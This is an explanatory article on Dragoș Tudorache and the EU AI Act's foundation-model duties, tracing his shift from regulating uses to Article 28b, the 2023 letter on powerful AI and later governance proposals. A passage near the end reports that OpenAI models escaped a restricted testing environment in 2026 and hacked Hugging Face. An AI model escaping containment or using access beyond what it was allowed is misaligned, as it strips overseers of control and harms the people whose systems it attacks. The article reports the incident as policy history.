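# Dragoș Tudorache and the foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

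## Tudorache's position before ChatGPT: regulate the use, not the model

Dragoș Tudorache is a Romanian liberal politician who, with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and that other firms adapt to many tasks. Tudorache helped write those duties in 2023 and defended them when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. In 2022, however, he had argued that the law should apply to particular uses of AI, and to the developer of an underlying model only once somebody gave the model a risky purpose.

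Tudorache is a lawyer and admits to knowing little about the technical side of AI. According to IAPP's *Dragoş Tudorache*, a profile from an association of privacy professionals, he began his career as a judge in Romania in 1997. He later became interior minister, and in 2019 he won a seat in the European Parliament, where he was a vice-president of the liberal group, Renew Europe. He pushed for a special committee on AI (AIDA) and then chaired it. When the Commission's proposal arrived, he sought to be rapporteur, the member who leads Parliament's work on a bill. Two committees ended up sharing the bill, so Benifei became co-rapporteur for the internal market committee and Tudorache for the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE).

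Tudorache explained his views at length in a conversation with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The transcript, CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, is undated. An event notice, Romanians of DC's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragoș Tudorache* (2022), gives the date as 19 September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

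When Allen asked how he had come to work on AI, Tudorache said that as interior minister he had read an article about how AI would change societies, economies and government, and how states would have to become platforms of a sort to deliver the services people expected. Eighteen months later he gave a different but compatible account. *A conversation with Dragoș Tudorache, the politician behind the AI Act* (Heikkilä, 2024), a newsletter of MIT Technology Review, traced his interest to 2015 and to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how machines far more capable than people might come about and what might follow. Bostrom worried about what a system could do regardless of its intended use, and Tudorache's legal position in 2022 left little room for that concern. Tudorache also gave this account after ChatGPT's release and after Parliament had passed the Act, so it is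 weak evidence of what he was thinking in 2022.

### The pyramid

The Commission drafts an EU law of this type. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each work out their own version. Once both have a position, they negotiate the differences with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The presidency of the Council passes to a different country every six months, and the country holding it does much of the redrafting. Slovenia held it in late 2021, France in the first half of 2022 and the Czech Republic in the second. Tudorache told Allen that he expected both positions by the end of 2022 and hoped for a finished law by the end of 2023.

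He described the Commission's proposal as a pyramid of risk. The EU would ban the uses at the top outright, such as subliminal manipulation of behaviour and, with some exceptions for law enforcement, real-time facial recognition in public spaces. The next level covers high-risk systems, whose uses are listed in an annex and include scoring people's credit and assessing students. Companies could sell these systems but would have to document them, explain to users how they work and enter them in an EU database. A smaller level below that covers applications such as deepfakes, which would require only a degree of transparency. Everything else, which he estimated at 80 to 90 percent of all AI, would be unregulated.

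Because AI keeps changing, Tudorache wanted to list its uses in an annex, which legislators can amend more easily than the body of a law. Regulators would keep the list current, working with the people who build AI and the people it affects. But because the annex listed uses, a technology released without a particular use in mind had no obvious place in it.

### Where liability starts

Allen then asked who would have to comply in a chain that runs from chip makers to the firm serving the end user. Tudorache answered, roughly, that a system comes within the law only when someone gives it a purpose that is prone to risk. In his example, a developer who writes code that is not on the market and affects nobody is "regulation free". If another company then feeds that code with data and adapts it to a purpose that is one of the listed risks, that company has made a "significant change" to the original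 (a concept that Parliament was then adding to the text) and becomes liable in the developer's place.

There is a decent case for regulating the use. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants knows what the software is for and can test it on that task. Someone who writes generic code may not know that it will ever be used to screen applicants.

Tudorache's example doesn't fit the supply chain for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. In his example, the first developer hands over code that still needs training, and the next company supplies the data. The developer of a foundation model does the expensive training itself, and the customer may add no more than a page of instructions. Any flaw introduced in training is there before the customer gets the model, and the customer will often have no way to find it. The example also treats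 having no assigned purpose and not being on the market as one condition. A company that sells access to a model capable of many tasks has put a product on the market without giving it any one purpose, so it would be free of regulation under the first test but not the second.

Allen tested the argument with an example. One company makes generic computer-vision software. Another adds knowledge of what rust looks like on industrial parts and sells the result to a factory or power plant that wants to know which parts to replace. Allen asked whether the middle company was the right one to regulate. Tudorache said yes, but that in this case all three would be exempt, because inspecting rusty parts uses no personal data and doesn't affect anyone's interests as an individual. He called this industrial AI and was pushing for a filter that would exclude it from the law. Allen suggested that the real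 reason was that industrial production already had its own safety rules, and Tudorache agreed with that too.

Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş Tudorache related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page in a database of Parliament's work, lists 361 amendments under his name. Number 1435, from June 2022, put the filter in writing. It would have exempted a system on the high-risk list if it used no biometric or personal data and was not intended to influence people's decisions or to make decisions affecting them. The exemption did not cover safety components of products. It was therefore narrower than the one he described in speech. Software that tells an engineer whether to replace a corroded part, for example, influences a person's decision, and in a power plant it may also be a safety component. If such software had been on the high-risk list, the amendment might well have left it there.

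Tudorache favoured self-assessment for high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, would check its own compliance without paying an outside certifier. He wanted the law to burden companies as little as possible. Others in Parliament wanted third-party assessment as an additional guarantee, and he partly conceded. His amendment 683 kept self-assessment as the general rule but reserved an outside check for remote biometric identification and for some systems that draw inferences from biometric data.

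Tudorache wanted enforcement to be more centralised at EU level than the Commission did. The Commission's proposal left enforcement to national authorities, which he thought "should not happen". Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies had faced different interpretations of the same rules in different countries. He also doubted that 27 governments could each attract enough people who understood AI. In April 2022, *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) proposed a stronger board of national authorities and Commission powers over infringements in three or more countries. By June Tudorache was proposing an independent AI Office that could issue binding decisions in disputes involving two or more member states. When he spoke to Allen, he called it a European AI Center and said that the name hardly mattered. He wanted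 a strong regulator with a short list of things to regulate, so his leniency towards model developers did not come from a general dislike of regulators.

### General-purpose AI in the drafts of 2021 and 2022

The Council's papers show that governments had already been rewriting rules on general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT was released in 2022.

In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency proposed adding Article 52a to the AI Act. Its progress report, Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), explained that when companies build general-purpose AI into other systems, the original provider may have little or no influence over whether the result complies. Under the new article, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself create any duties, and whoever used the system for a purpose covered by the law would become the provider.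 Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, which says that systems for tasks such as speech recognition, translation and question answering "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Tudorache made the same argument about the value chain to Allen ten months later.

France removed the article. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), placed duties on the provider of any general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The provider would have had to manage risks and data quality, keep technical documentation for ten years, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. It would also have had to give companies further down the chain the information they needed to comply. These duties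 applied to pre-trained models whether or not the customer would train them further, an arrangement missing from Tudorache's example. Because general-purpose systems lacked an intended purpose, the draft also specified that references to "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules meant a system's possible use.

The draft had large gaps, although its obligations look like the opposite of "regulation free". It exempted micro, small and medium-sized firms. Any other provider could avoid the obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it acted in good faith and had no sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A strict regulator could have used that condition to refuse the exemption, because a company whose model can do almost anything has some reason to expect misuse, but a lenient one could have accepted the written exclusion as enough.

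The argument over the French text was public. ITIF's *Should the EU Regulate General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2022), the notice for a webinar at another Washington think tank, summarises the case in favour. Supporters argued that high-risk applications rely on these models and saw no other way to keep the risks of such applications low. The webinar took place on 13 September, six days before Tudorache spoke with Allen.

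In the end the governments put off deciding how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, with a separate title on general-purpose AI. This was six days after ChatGPT's release. The high-risk rules would not apply to general-purpose systems directly. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explained that an implementing act, a detailed measure adopted later under the main law, would specify how the rules applied, based on an impact assessment.

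Parliament's papers from the same year are harder to interpret. In their April draft, Benifei and Tudorache opposed excluding any type of AI system in advance, "including general purpose AI". This rejected the Slovenian approach and is hard to reconcile with what Tudorache told Allen five months later. But the same passage limits the Act's obligations to forbidden practices, high-risk systems and certain systems that require transparency, so a general-purpose model without an assigned use would have had no obligations despite not being exempt. The co-rapporteurs did add that a provider unable to meet its obligations for objective reasons should be able to share them with users by agreement, which assumes that the provider had some. They presented the draft as the points on which they could easily agree, so it may not show what Tudorache would have written alone.

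The draft added to the high-risk list any system meant to generate, from limited human input, complex text that a reader would mistake for human work, such as news articles, novels or scientific papers. The co-rapporteurs called these systems "AI authors". In June Tudorache proposed an exception for text that a human reviews and for which someone in the EU takes editorial responsibility or is liable. He evidently knew, months before ChatGPT, that machines could write passable prose, and he treated this as another use to add to the high-risk list.

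His other amendments from June 2022 followed the same logic. Amendment 2033 would have required the original provider of a high-risk system to pass on information to a company that took over as its provider, but it covered only systems that were high-risk from the start. Another member's amendment, number 717 in Parltrack, explicitly addressed suppliers of general-purpose AI. Tudorache's amendments to the definitions, the high-risk rules and the duties of providers contain nothing similar. He did propose a special article for one new technology, the metaverse. This proposal, amendment 902, would have extended the Act to AI in virtual worlds where people keep a permanent identity and spend real money.

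By the end of 2022, he considered general-purpose AI an open question. IEAI's *Governance*, a summary of an online talk he gave on 8 December, lists it last among the likely disputes, after biometric identification, predictive policing and the definition of high-risk AI. He expected Parliament to vote in March 2023. It voted in June, on a text that included duties for providers of foundation models.

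## Parliament's rules for foundation models, February to June 2023

Parliament first responded to ChatGPT by adding one more use to the high-risk list, the method Tudorache had defended in 2022. On 6 February 2023 he and Benifei circulated a new draft of the annex. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, a summary of a report by the news site Euractiv, describes a new generative AI category that would make text high-risk if a reader could mistake it for human work. Aleksandr Tiulkanov's *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a newsletter post, quotes the Euractiv report on an exception for text that a human had reviewed and for which a person or organisation was legally liable.

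The idea went back to the co-rapporteurs' "AI authors" category of April 2022. Each of them tabled his own version that June. Benifei's made an exception for evidently artistic, creative or fictional text. The exception in the joint draft, as Euractiv reported it in February 2023, is close to Tudorache's, so the draft seems to have followed him on this point.

If ChatGPT had fallen into the new category, OpenAI would have had to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment. Tiulkanov argued that ChatGPT fell outside it because the person typing knows that a machine is answering and reads the answer before using it. That reading seems too generous, because Tudorache's 2022 wording limited the exception to systems used "exclusively" for reviewed content, and OpenAI could hardly promise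 that every customer who connected its model to other software would use it that way.

Critics disagreed over whether the listing was too broad or too narrow. The Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) objected that it would cover the writing aid Grammarly and the programming tool GitHub Copilot, and that inventing a passage is harmless in a novel but not in a scientific journal. Axel Voss, a German conservative who followed the bill for his group, complained that it would classify as high-risk many activities that were "not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The European Conservative quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, as saying that other general-purpose systems also presented risks and ought to be regulated.

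Both complaints arose because the entry named a capability, writing complex text, while the other entries in the annex name a purpose, such as hiring or border control. A model can write complex text for almost any purpose, so the entry covered harmless uses along with harmful ones, and it still missed models that produce images or code. Helberger and Diakopoulos made a similar point that February in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), arguing that people use ChatGPT in so many contexts that it challenges any scheme for sorting AI by the risk of its use.

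### From audits to a separate tier

By 7 March, ChatGPT was sending EU rulemakers "back to the drawing board", according to *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* in Politico (Volpicelli, 2023). A week later, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the co-rapporteurs presented a paper on general-purpose AI. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) relayed Euractiv's account of the proposals, which would have required OpenAI to submit its models to external audits of their performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can work out why a model produces its outputs). OpenAI would also have had to look for biases in its training data, reduce them, and document any risks it could not remove. These duties would have applied whatever the customer did with the model, a break with what Tudorache had told Allen six months earlier.

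A draft of 14 April, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), moved the duties into a separate article, 28b, and applied them to "foundational models". This version was in some ways the most demanding, requiring independent experts to help manage risks and evaluate the model. A provider such as OpenAI would have had to obtain identity documents and a written promise of lawful use from each company building on its model, then check samples of those customers to see how they were really using it. If it sold access as an online service, it would have had to keep helping customers comply for as long as they used the service, unless it handed over the model with extensive information or restricted the service so that they could comply alone. The AI Office was to set a threshold for "large training runs" and keep a record of the known ones.

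On 26 April Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the co-rapporteurs had deleted the high-risk entry from the annex, most likely because Article 28b had made it unnecessary. The new article already contained special duties for generative AI, covered images and audio as well as text, and did not require anyone to argue that a spelling checker was as dangerous as software for screening asylum seekers. Deleting the entry also removed something Voss's group disliked just before the co-rapporteurs needed the group's votes.

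The committees had planned to vote that same day. They postponed the vote because systems such as ChatGPT had made members reconsider the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. The political groups reached a deal on 27 April. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the deal confirmed the stricter duties for foundation models, and that the only significant late change in this area concerned generative AI. The deal also narrowed the high-risk category, so that a system used for a listed purpose would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

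The two committees adopted the report on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*). The full Parliament followed on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

### What Article 28b required

Article 28b, which appears in full in the committees' report (European Parliament, 2023), applied to providers of foundation models. The report defined a foundation model as one that was trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. This was almost word for word the March definition of general-purpose AI. Parliament now defined general-purpose AI more loosely, as a system that people can use for a wide range of applications it was not specifically designed for. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation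 of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* sets the two new definitions side by side. Article 28b applied to a general-purpose system only if it was built on a foundation model, and then the duties fell on the model's provider.

The definition set no minimum size. A provider had to comply before releasing the model, whether it sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

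The provider's first duty was to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and throughout development, and to document those it could not remove. The clause is poorly drafted. It requires the provider to "demonstrate" something about the identification and reduction of these risks, but lacks the verb that would say what. The intention is clear enough, though a company facing a fine might have disputed it. The harder problem is that almost any misuse of a model that can do almost anything is foreseeable to somebody.

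The provider could use only datasets that it had subjected to "appropriate data governance". In particular, it had to check whether its sources were suitable or biased, and address any bias.

The model also had to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety, cybersecurity and corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it) throughout its life. The provider had to assess this through appropriate methods "such as" evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing. In March the co-rapporteurs had wanted external audits, and the draft of 14 April had called for outside experts without qualification. The adopted text mentioned them only as an example of a suitable method, so a provider could have argued that its own staff were enough. The article also no longer included the customer checks.

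The provider had to write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. It also had to run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Judging by the April draft, an entry would include the model's data sources, capabilities and limits, remaining risks and why they remained, computing power and training time, and test results. Parliament also added a duty to reduce energy use, though most of this duty would apply only once technical standards existed.

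Providers of models used in generative AI had three further duties. They had to meet the Act's transparency rules, which the European Parliament summarises as disclosing that AI had generated the content. They also had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against illegal content, without prejudice to freedom of expression, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data protected by copyright. The April draft had required them to document and disclose that use, without mentioning a summary. The new wording did not require a complete inventory, but it left unclear how much detail was enough, for example whether a novelist should be able to tell if her books had been used.

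A provider that broke these rules could be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. But Article 28b did not require the provider to get an authority's approval before releasing a model.

### A recruitment firm buys a model

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive answers. A small recruitment firm uses it to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and runs the tool for its clients. Suppose also that the model learned from its training data to rate people with certain surnames lower.

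Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the firm would have been the provider of a high-risk system, because employment was on the high-risk list, as Borella (2023) notes, and the firm had put the system into service under its own name. It would have been responsible for data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment. The developer, which had sold a model with no particular purpose, would have had no obligations under the Act. The firm would therefore have had to answer for training data it had never seen, and if the developer refused to describe the data, the proposal's articles gave the firm no right to insist.

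Parliament's text would have left the firm as the provider of a high-risk system, since a tool that determines which CVs a client reads would surely pass the new test of significant risk. But before the firm became a customer, the developer would have had to examine its data for bias and test, document and register the model. Because the firm had built the model directly into a high-risk system, Article 28 would also have required the developer to supply the technical documentation, information about the model's capabilities, and technical access or other help that the firm needed to comply. The two would have had to set out this assistance in a written agreement. If the developer had used its bargaining power to impose a term passing its own fines on to the firm, that term would not have bound the firm.

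The firm would have had more to do as well, since it also used the tool. As the deployer, Parliament's word for the organisation that uses a system, it would have had to assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that AI was helping to decide about them. Before first using the tool, it would have had to assess the effect on fundamental rights, including the risks to marginalised groups. If it found no way to deal with those risks, it could not have used the tool. The developer might have found the bias against surnames in the training data, and the firm might have found it by comparing how the tool ranked similar CVs, but neither was certain to.

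### Tudorache's reasons, and his share of the text

Tudorache gave his reasons in the plenary debate of 13 June, the day before the vote. According to the verbatim record, European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023), he said that hoping companies will regulate themselves "is not enough to safeguard our citizens". He admitted that generative AI based on powerful foundation models had taken him "by surprise and by storm". He also wanted safety in models "potentially used by millions of smaller companies and start-ups" and by hundreds of millions of people. This last reason departed from his view in 2022, when he had treated the first developer in the chain as somebody whose code affected nobody. He was now describing a developer whose product reached the public, often through small firms that could not inspect it.

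It is hard to establish how much of Article 28b was Tudorache's own work. He and Benifei issued the drafts jointly, and Daily Sabah reported Benifei as saying that each round meant talking to some 20 members. The April draft offers a clue, because it cites by number the 2022 amendments that parts of it draw on. For the duty to pass documentation to a company that takes over as provider, it cites amendment 2033, Tudorache's narrower version of that duty. The adopted text extended the duty to foundation models built into high-risk systems. The draft cites no 2022 amendment for Article 28b, which suggests that the negotiators wrote it from scratch in 2023.

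Benifei and Tudorache also stressed different things in the debate. Benifei presented the text as an answer to existing risks rather than futuristic ones, and spoke of discrimination, illegal content and the environmental cost of training. He wanted the coming negotiations to make the requirement for watermarks on AI-generated content more explicit. He supported voluntary codes for the period before the law applied, as long as nobody tried to substitute them for binding rules. Tudorache talked more about governance and Europe's ability to keep up with the technology. Voss's group had also accepted the compromise, but he still called the project too unbalanced and complained of proposals driven by fear.

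Tudorache told Agence Europe in May that the negotiators had modelled the fines on the EU's recent laws on digital platforms, and that the Act would need one to two years to become fully effective while governments hired staff. He told Table.Media that spring, in *AI rapporteur* (2023), that the Council had thought the previous autumn that it was too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. He added, "I think the reality has changed since the fall".

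That described the Council's timing fairly but its position less so. The governments' text of December 2022 did provide for high-risk requirements for general-purpose AI and postponed only their content. In March, Meyer even thought the two institutions roughly agreed. They still differed on when a duty would begin. The Council was concerned with general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, whereas Parliament wrote requirements for the models themselves directly into the law. Council of the EU (2023), a later negotiating paper, concluded that the two approaches focused on different parts of the value chain but seemed to arise from the same concerns. In the autumn of 2022 Tudorache himself had thought it wrong to regulate a developer whose model had no assigned purpose, so France's draft of May 2022 was ahead of him on this question.

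### Whether duties on models abandon the risk-based design

Computer Weekly reported that CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, accused Parliament of "abandoning the risk-based structure of the act". The group objected partly to the longer lists of banned and high-risk uses. Luke Scanlon, a technology lawyer, criticized the rules for models more directly. In Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, he argued that with more than 150,000 open-source models available to any developer, the law could plausibly regulate only the outcomes of use, and that checking a model against fixed rules, as if it were a finished product, was at odds with how people develop AI. In the June debate, a day before Parliament voted for foundation-model rules that did not depend on use, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, still praised "the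 focus on the use of technology" as the future-proof approach.

The reply is that a flaw in a model reaches every product built on it. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, warned in a 2023 paper that if fewer and fewer machines inform more and more decisions, their errors could grow into structural disadvantages for society. Kai Zenner, who worked for Voss, described Parliament's aim in similar terms. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that Parliament wanted to deal with harms such as language biases early in development, whatever the final application. The April draft added that companies further down the chain have no control over how the developer builds the model. In 2021, Slovenia had argued for exempting developers because they had little influence over what their customers did. Both observations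 are true, and together they support dividing the duties, as Parliament did in the recruitment example.

The reply works for biased data or weak security, because a thousand recruitment firms cannot each repair the same training set, and making them try would be wasteful even if they could. It works less well for harms that depend on the setting, such as an invented quotation that is harmless in a novel but serious in a court filing, because the developer can't test for every setting in advance.

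Scanlon's objection is stronger against the breadth of Article 28b than against the idea of regulating models. A university that released a modest open-source model would have had the same duties as OpenAI, though far fewer products might depend on its work. Regulators would have had some room to ask less of the university because the article required "appropriate" measures, but Parliament's text did not distinguish between the two. If models should be regulated because their flaws spread, the duties should have grown with the number of people a model could affect or with what it could do.

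## Tudorache on powerful AI and global governance

Two months before Parliament voted on Article 28b, Tudorache and eleven other members of Parliament singled out the most capable models in an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They published it on 17 April 2023, three days after the draft that introduced the article. The date comes from Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. Tudorache and Benifei signed first, followed by Voss and nine others who were handling the bill for their political groups or for other committees. The signatories came from five groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR, so the letter is better evidence of what Parliament's negotiators could agree on than of what Tudorache himself thought.

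### What the twelve members asked for

The signatories admitted that AI was moving faster and less predictably than policymakers around the world had anticipated. The public release of powerful systems and a year of rapid improvement in AI that generates complex content had prompted them "to pause and reflect on our work". Some national authorities had acted before Parliament did. The Next Web reported that France, Spain and Italy had opened privacy investigations into ChatGPT and that Italy had temporarily banned it.

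The members described the AI Act as a risk-based law for "specific high-risk use-cases" and said that it also needed "a complementary set of preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose systems. In their account, the use-case approach was right for what it covered but did not cover everything. This is a fair description of the bill, which kept its list of high-risk uses, but less so of Tudorache's own position, because duties for developers reversed the answer he had given Allen in 2022.

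The signatories did not define "very powerful" AI. They used the phrase alongside "foundation models" and "powerful General Purpose AI systems", as if all three meant much the same thing. Parliament did not single out the most capable models either in the duties it adopted in June.

The members promised to put rules for foundation models into the Act, though the draft already contained some. They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit to agree on preliminary principles for the development, control and deployment of very powerful AI. They wanted the heads of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating transatlantic policy, to settle a preliminary agenda for the summit at their next meeting. They also wanted the European Parliament and the US Congress involved, because legislators would have to turn any principles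 into law.

The signatories asked democratic countries to reflect on systems of governance, oversight and support for the development of very powerful AI. They invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to exercise restraint and responsibility. The Jerusalem Post, carrying a Reuters report, combined the two requests. But the signatories asked only the second group for restraint, although OpenAI, whose chatbot had caused much of the alarm, is American.

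Companies and laboratories were to show an "ever-increasing sense of responsibility", work harder on safety, be more open with regulators and keep control over how their AI evolved. These expectations had no deadline or test of compliance, so a company could have claimed that it already met them.

### The pause letter

A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter with a much more specific request. More than 1,000 technology figures, including Elon Musk, wanted a six-month pause in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-April, over 26,000 people had signed the letter, according to The Next Web. The signatories warned of misinformation and of machines that might outnumber and replace people. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?* quotes one of their questions: "Should we risk the loss of control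 of our civilization?"

The twelve members shared "some of the concerns" but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without saying which. The Next Web reported that they found a number of the statements "unnecessarily alarmist". That phrase is stronger and does not appear in the joint letter.

The members also said they agreed with the pause letter's "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". Reuters reported the wording as "political action", which would have been a stronger commitment. Neither version includes the pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, nevertheless told Reuters that he was "delighted", that a key aim had been to bring the conversation about regulation into the mainstream, and that the members could think whatever they wanted "as long as they do the right thing".

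The two letters start from much the same premise. The members wrote that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it". They chose to close that gap only by speeding up governance, not by slowing development. There was a reasonable case for this, since a pause depended on laboratories agreeing to stop, whereas Parliament had a bill that could bind them. In the June debate Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, likewise rejected a pause in favour of a clear legal framework.

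But Breton also reminded members that the Act would not take effect until 2026. (His speech is in the French version of the verbatim record, European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023).) For about three years, the negotiators would have had little to use against a dangerous new model except their appeal to companies' sense of responsibility. They had just admitted that they had misjudged the speed of AI, so they had some reason to worry about that delay. A six-month pause would also have ended before the law applied, though it might have given regulators time to prepare.

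### The risks Tudorache named

In his 2023 statements, Tudorache spoke most concretely about misuse by governments. "We don't want mass surveillance", he told Parliament in June, before rejecting social scoring and predictive policing as things China did. On generative AI, he mentioned the content models produce and the copyrighted material in their training data. He also urged governments to rethink education and retraining so that the AI revolution would "leave no one behind".

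He had less to say about disinformation. Breton raised it in the June debate, with European elections approaching, but Tudorache did not raise it in his two speeches. He brought up misinformation with Axios in September to argue that a voluntary code had failed to deal with social media. In the same interview, he complained about relying on companies' "own moral compass" to decide what is safe, but he did not extend that complaint to the power a few firms might accumulate. He also did not discuss private misuse of models in these statements, such as using them to help build weapons or break into computers.

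Tudorache's view on loss of control is harder to judge. The April letter's request that companies "maintain control" over the evolution of their AI comes close to mentioning it, as does the passage about "our ability to steer it." But both are the joint words of twelve people, and neither explains how control might fail. The second phrase could refer to a model escaping its developer or to a government writing its laws too slowly, which are different problems.

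Tudorache expressed no view on human extinction in the April letter, the June speeches or the Axios interview. In June, Benifei described it as one of the alarms that big technology companies were themselves raising, and set it against the existing risks the bill was meant to address. European Business Review notes that von der Leyen, by contrast, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on "the risk of extinction" from AI in her State of the Union speech that September. Tudorache said that digital giants were "fearing their own products" and used this as a reason to legislate now. He did not say whether he thought the fear was justified, and his interest in Bostrom's book does not show whether he did.

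Tudorache later returned to describing risk in terms of use. In an undated interview with Governance Intelligence, given about a month after the Act was finalised, he spoke of risks "inherent to the way this technology is being used in certain contexts". He was advising companies that mostly buy AI, so the phrasing is weak evidence of his broader view, but it is close to how he had explained the law before ChatGPT was released.

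### From the letter to Bletchley Park

Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, within seven months of the members' call for Biden and von der Leyen to convene one. Biden did not attend, but Taylor Wessing (2023) lists von der Leyen, the UN secretary-general António Guterres and the US vice-president Kamala Harris among those present, along with representatives from China.

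Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. Burness Paull (2023) describes the US commerce secretary and a Chinese vice-minister joining their British host on stage. It was a broader gathering than a summit led by Brussels and Washington might have drawn. The countries agreed to study the dangers and build strategies across borders. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, they concentrated on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, and on risks in areas such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. This focus was closer to the letter's "very powerful" AI than anything in Parliament's June text. At the summit, von der Leyen called for safety standards "accepted worldwide", Agence Europe reported, but the Declaration set no binding ones. South Korea agreed to host a second summit six months later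 and France a third.

The transatlantic request led towards voluntary measures. A notice for a Brussels conference on 8 November, published under his name (Tudorache, 2023), mentions that the EU and the US were working on voluntary codes of conduct, and that the G7 group of large democracies was trying to agree on rules for generative AI through the Hiroshima process. Of all the results, the Hiroshima process best fits the letter's appeal to democratic countries. Vestager had told Parliament in June that voluntary commitments could serve until binding obligations arrived, and that the world would eventually need a response from the United Nations.

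The week before the members invited non-democratic countries to show restraint, China's cyberspace regulator published draft measures that would require companies to submit security assessments to the authorities before launching generative AI services. On this point the Chinese draft went further than Parliament's, which did not require an authority's approval before release, but the measures do not show that China was slowing its pursuit of powerful AI.

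Companies responded to the appeal for openness by lobbying as well as talking. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the EU's draft was "over-regulating" and that he had heard it would be pulled back. Tudorache replied that he did not expect it to be diluted "anytime soon" and invited Altman to Parliament, according to Daily Sabah. Altman then withdrew a threat to leave Europe. Tudorache also told Reuters that week, in a remark carried by ThePrint, that he saw no reason why any company would "shy away from transparency".

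The request that companies keep control of their AI fared worse. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models. The AI Act requires measures against losing control of a model, but it generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the regulator could do much about the breach. Voss, who had signed the 2023 letter, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

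### The monitoring body proposed in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a new appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Von der Leyen and the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia signed it. Stanciuc counted 21 countries besides the Commission (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and by early November the number had reached about 30, according to Teraz.sk (*Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*, 2026).

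These leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks, whereas the members in 2023 had asked companies for more responsibility. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Tudorache had told Parliament in June 2023 that Europe should invest politically in "a global framework", but neither he nor the other signatories of the April letter had proposed a permanent body to run one.

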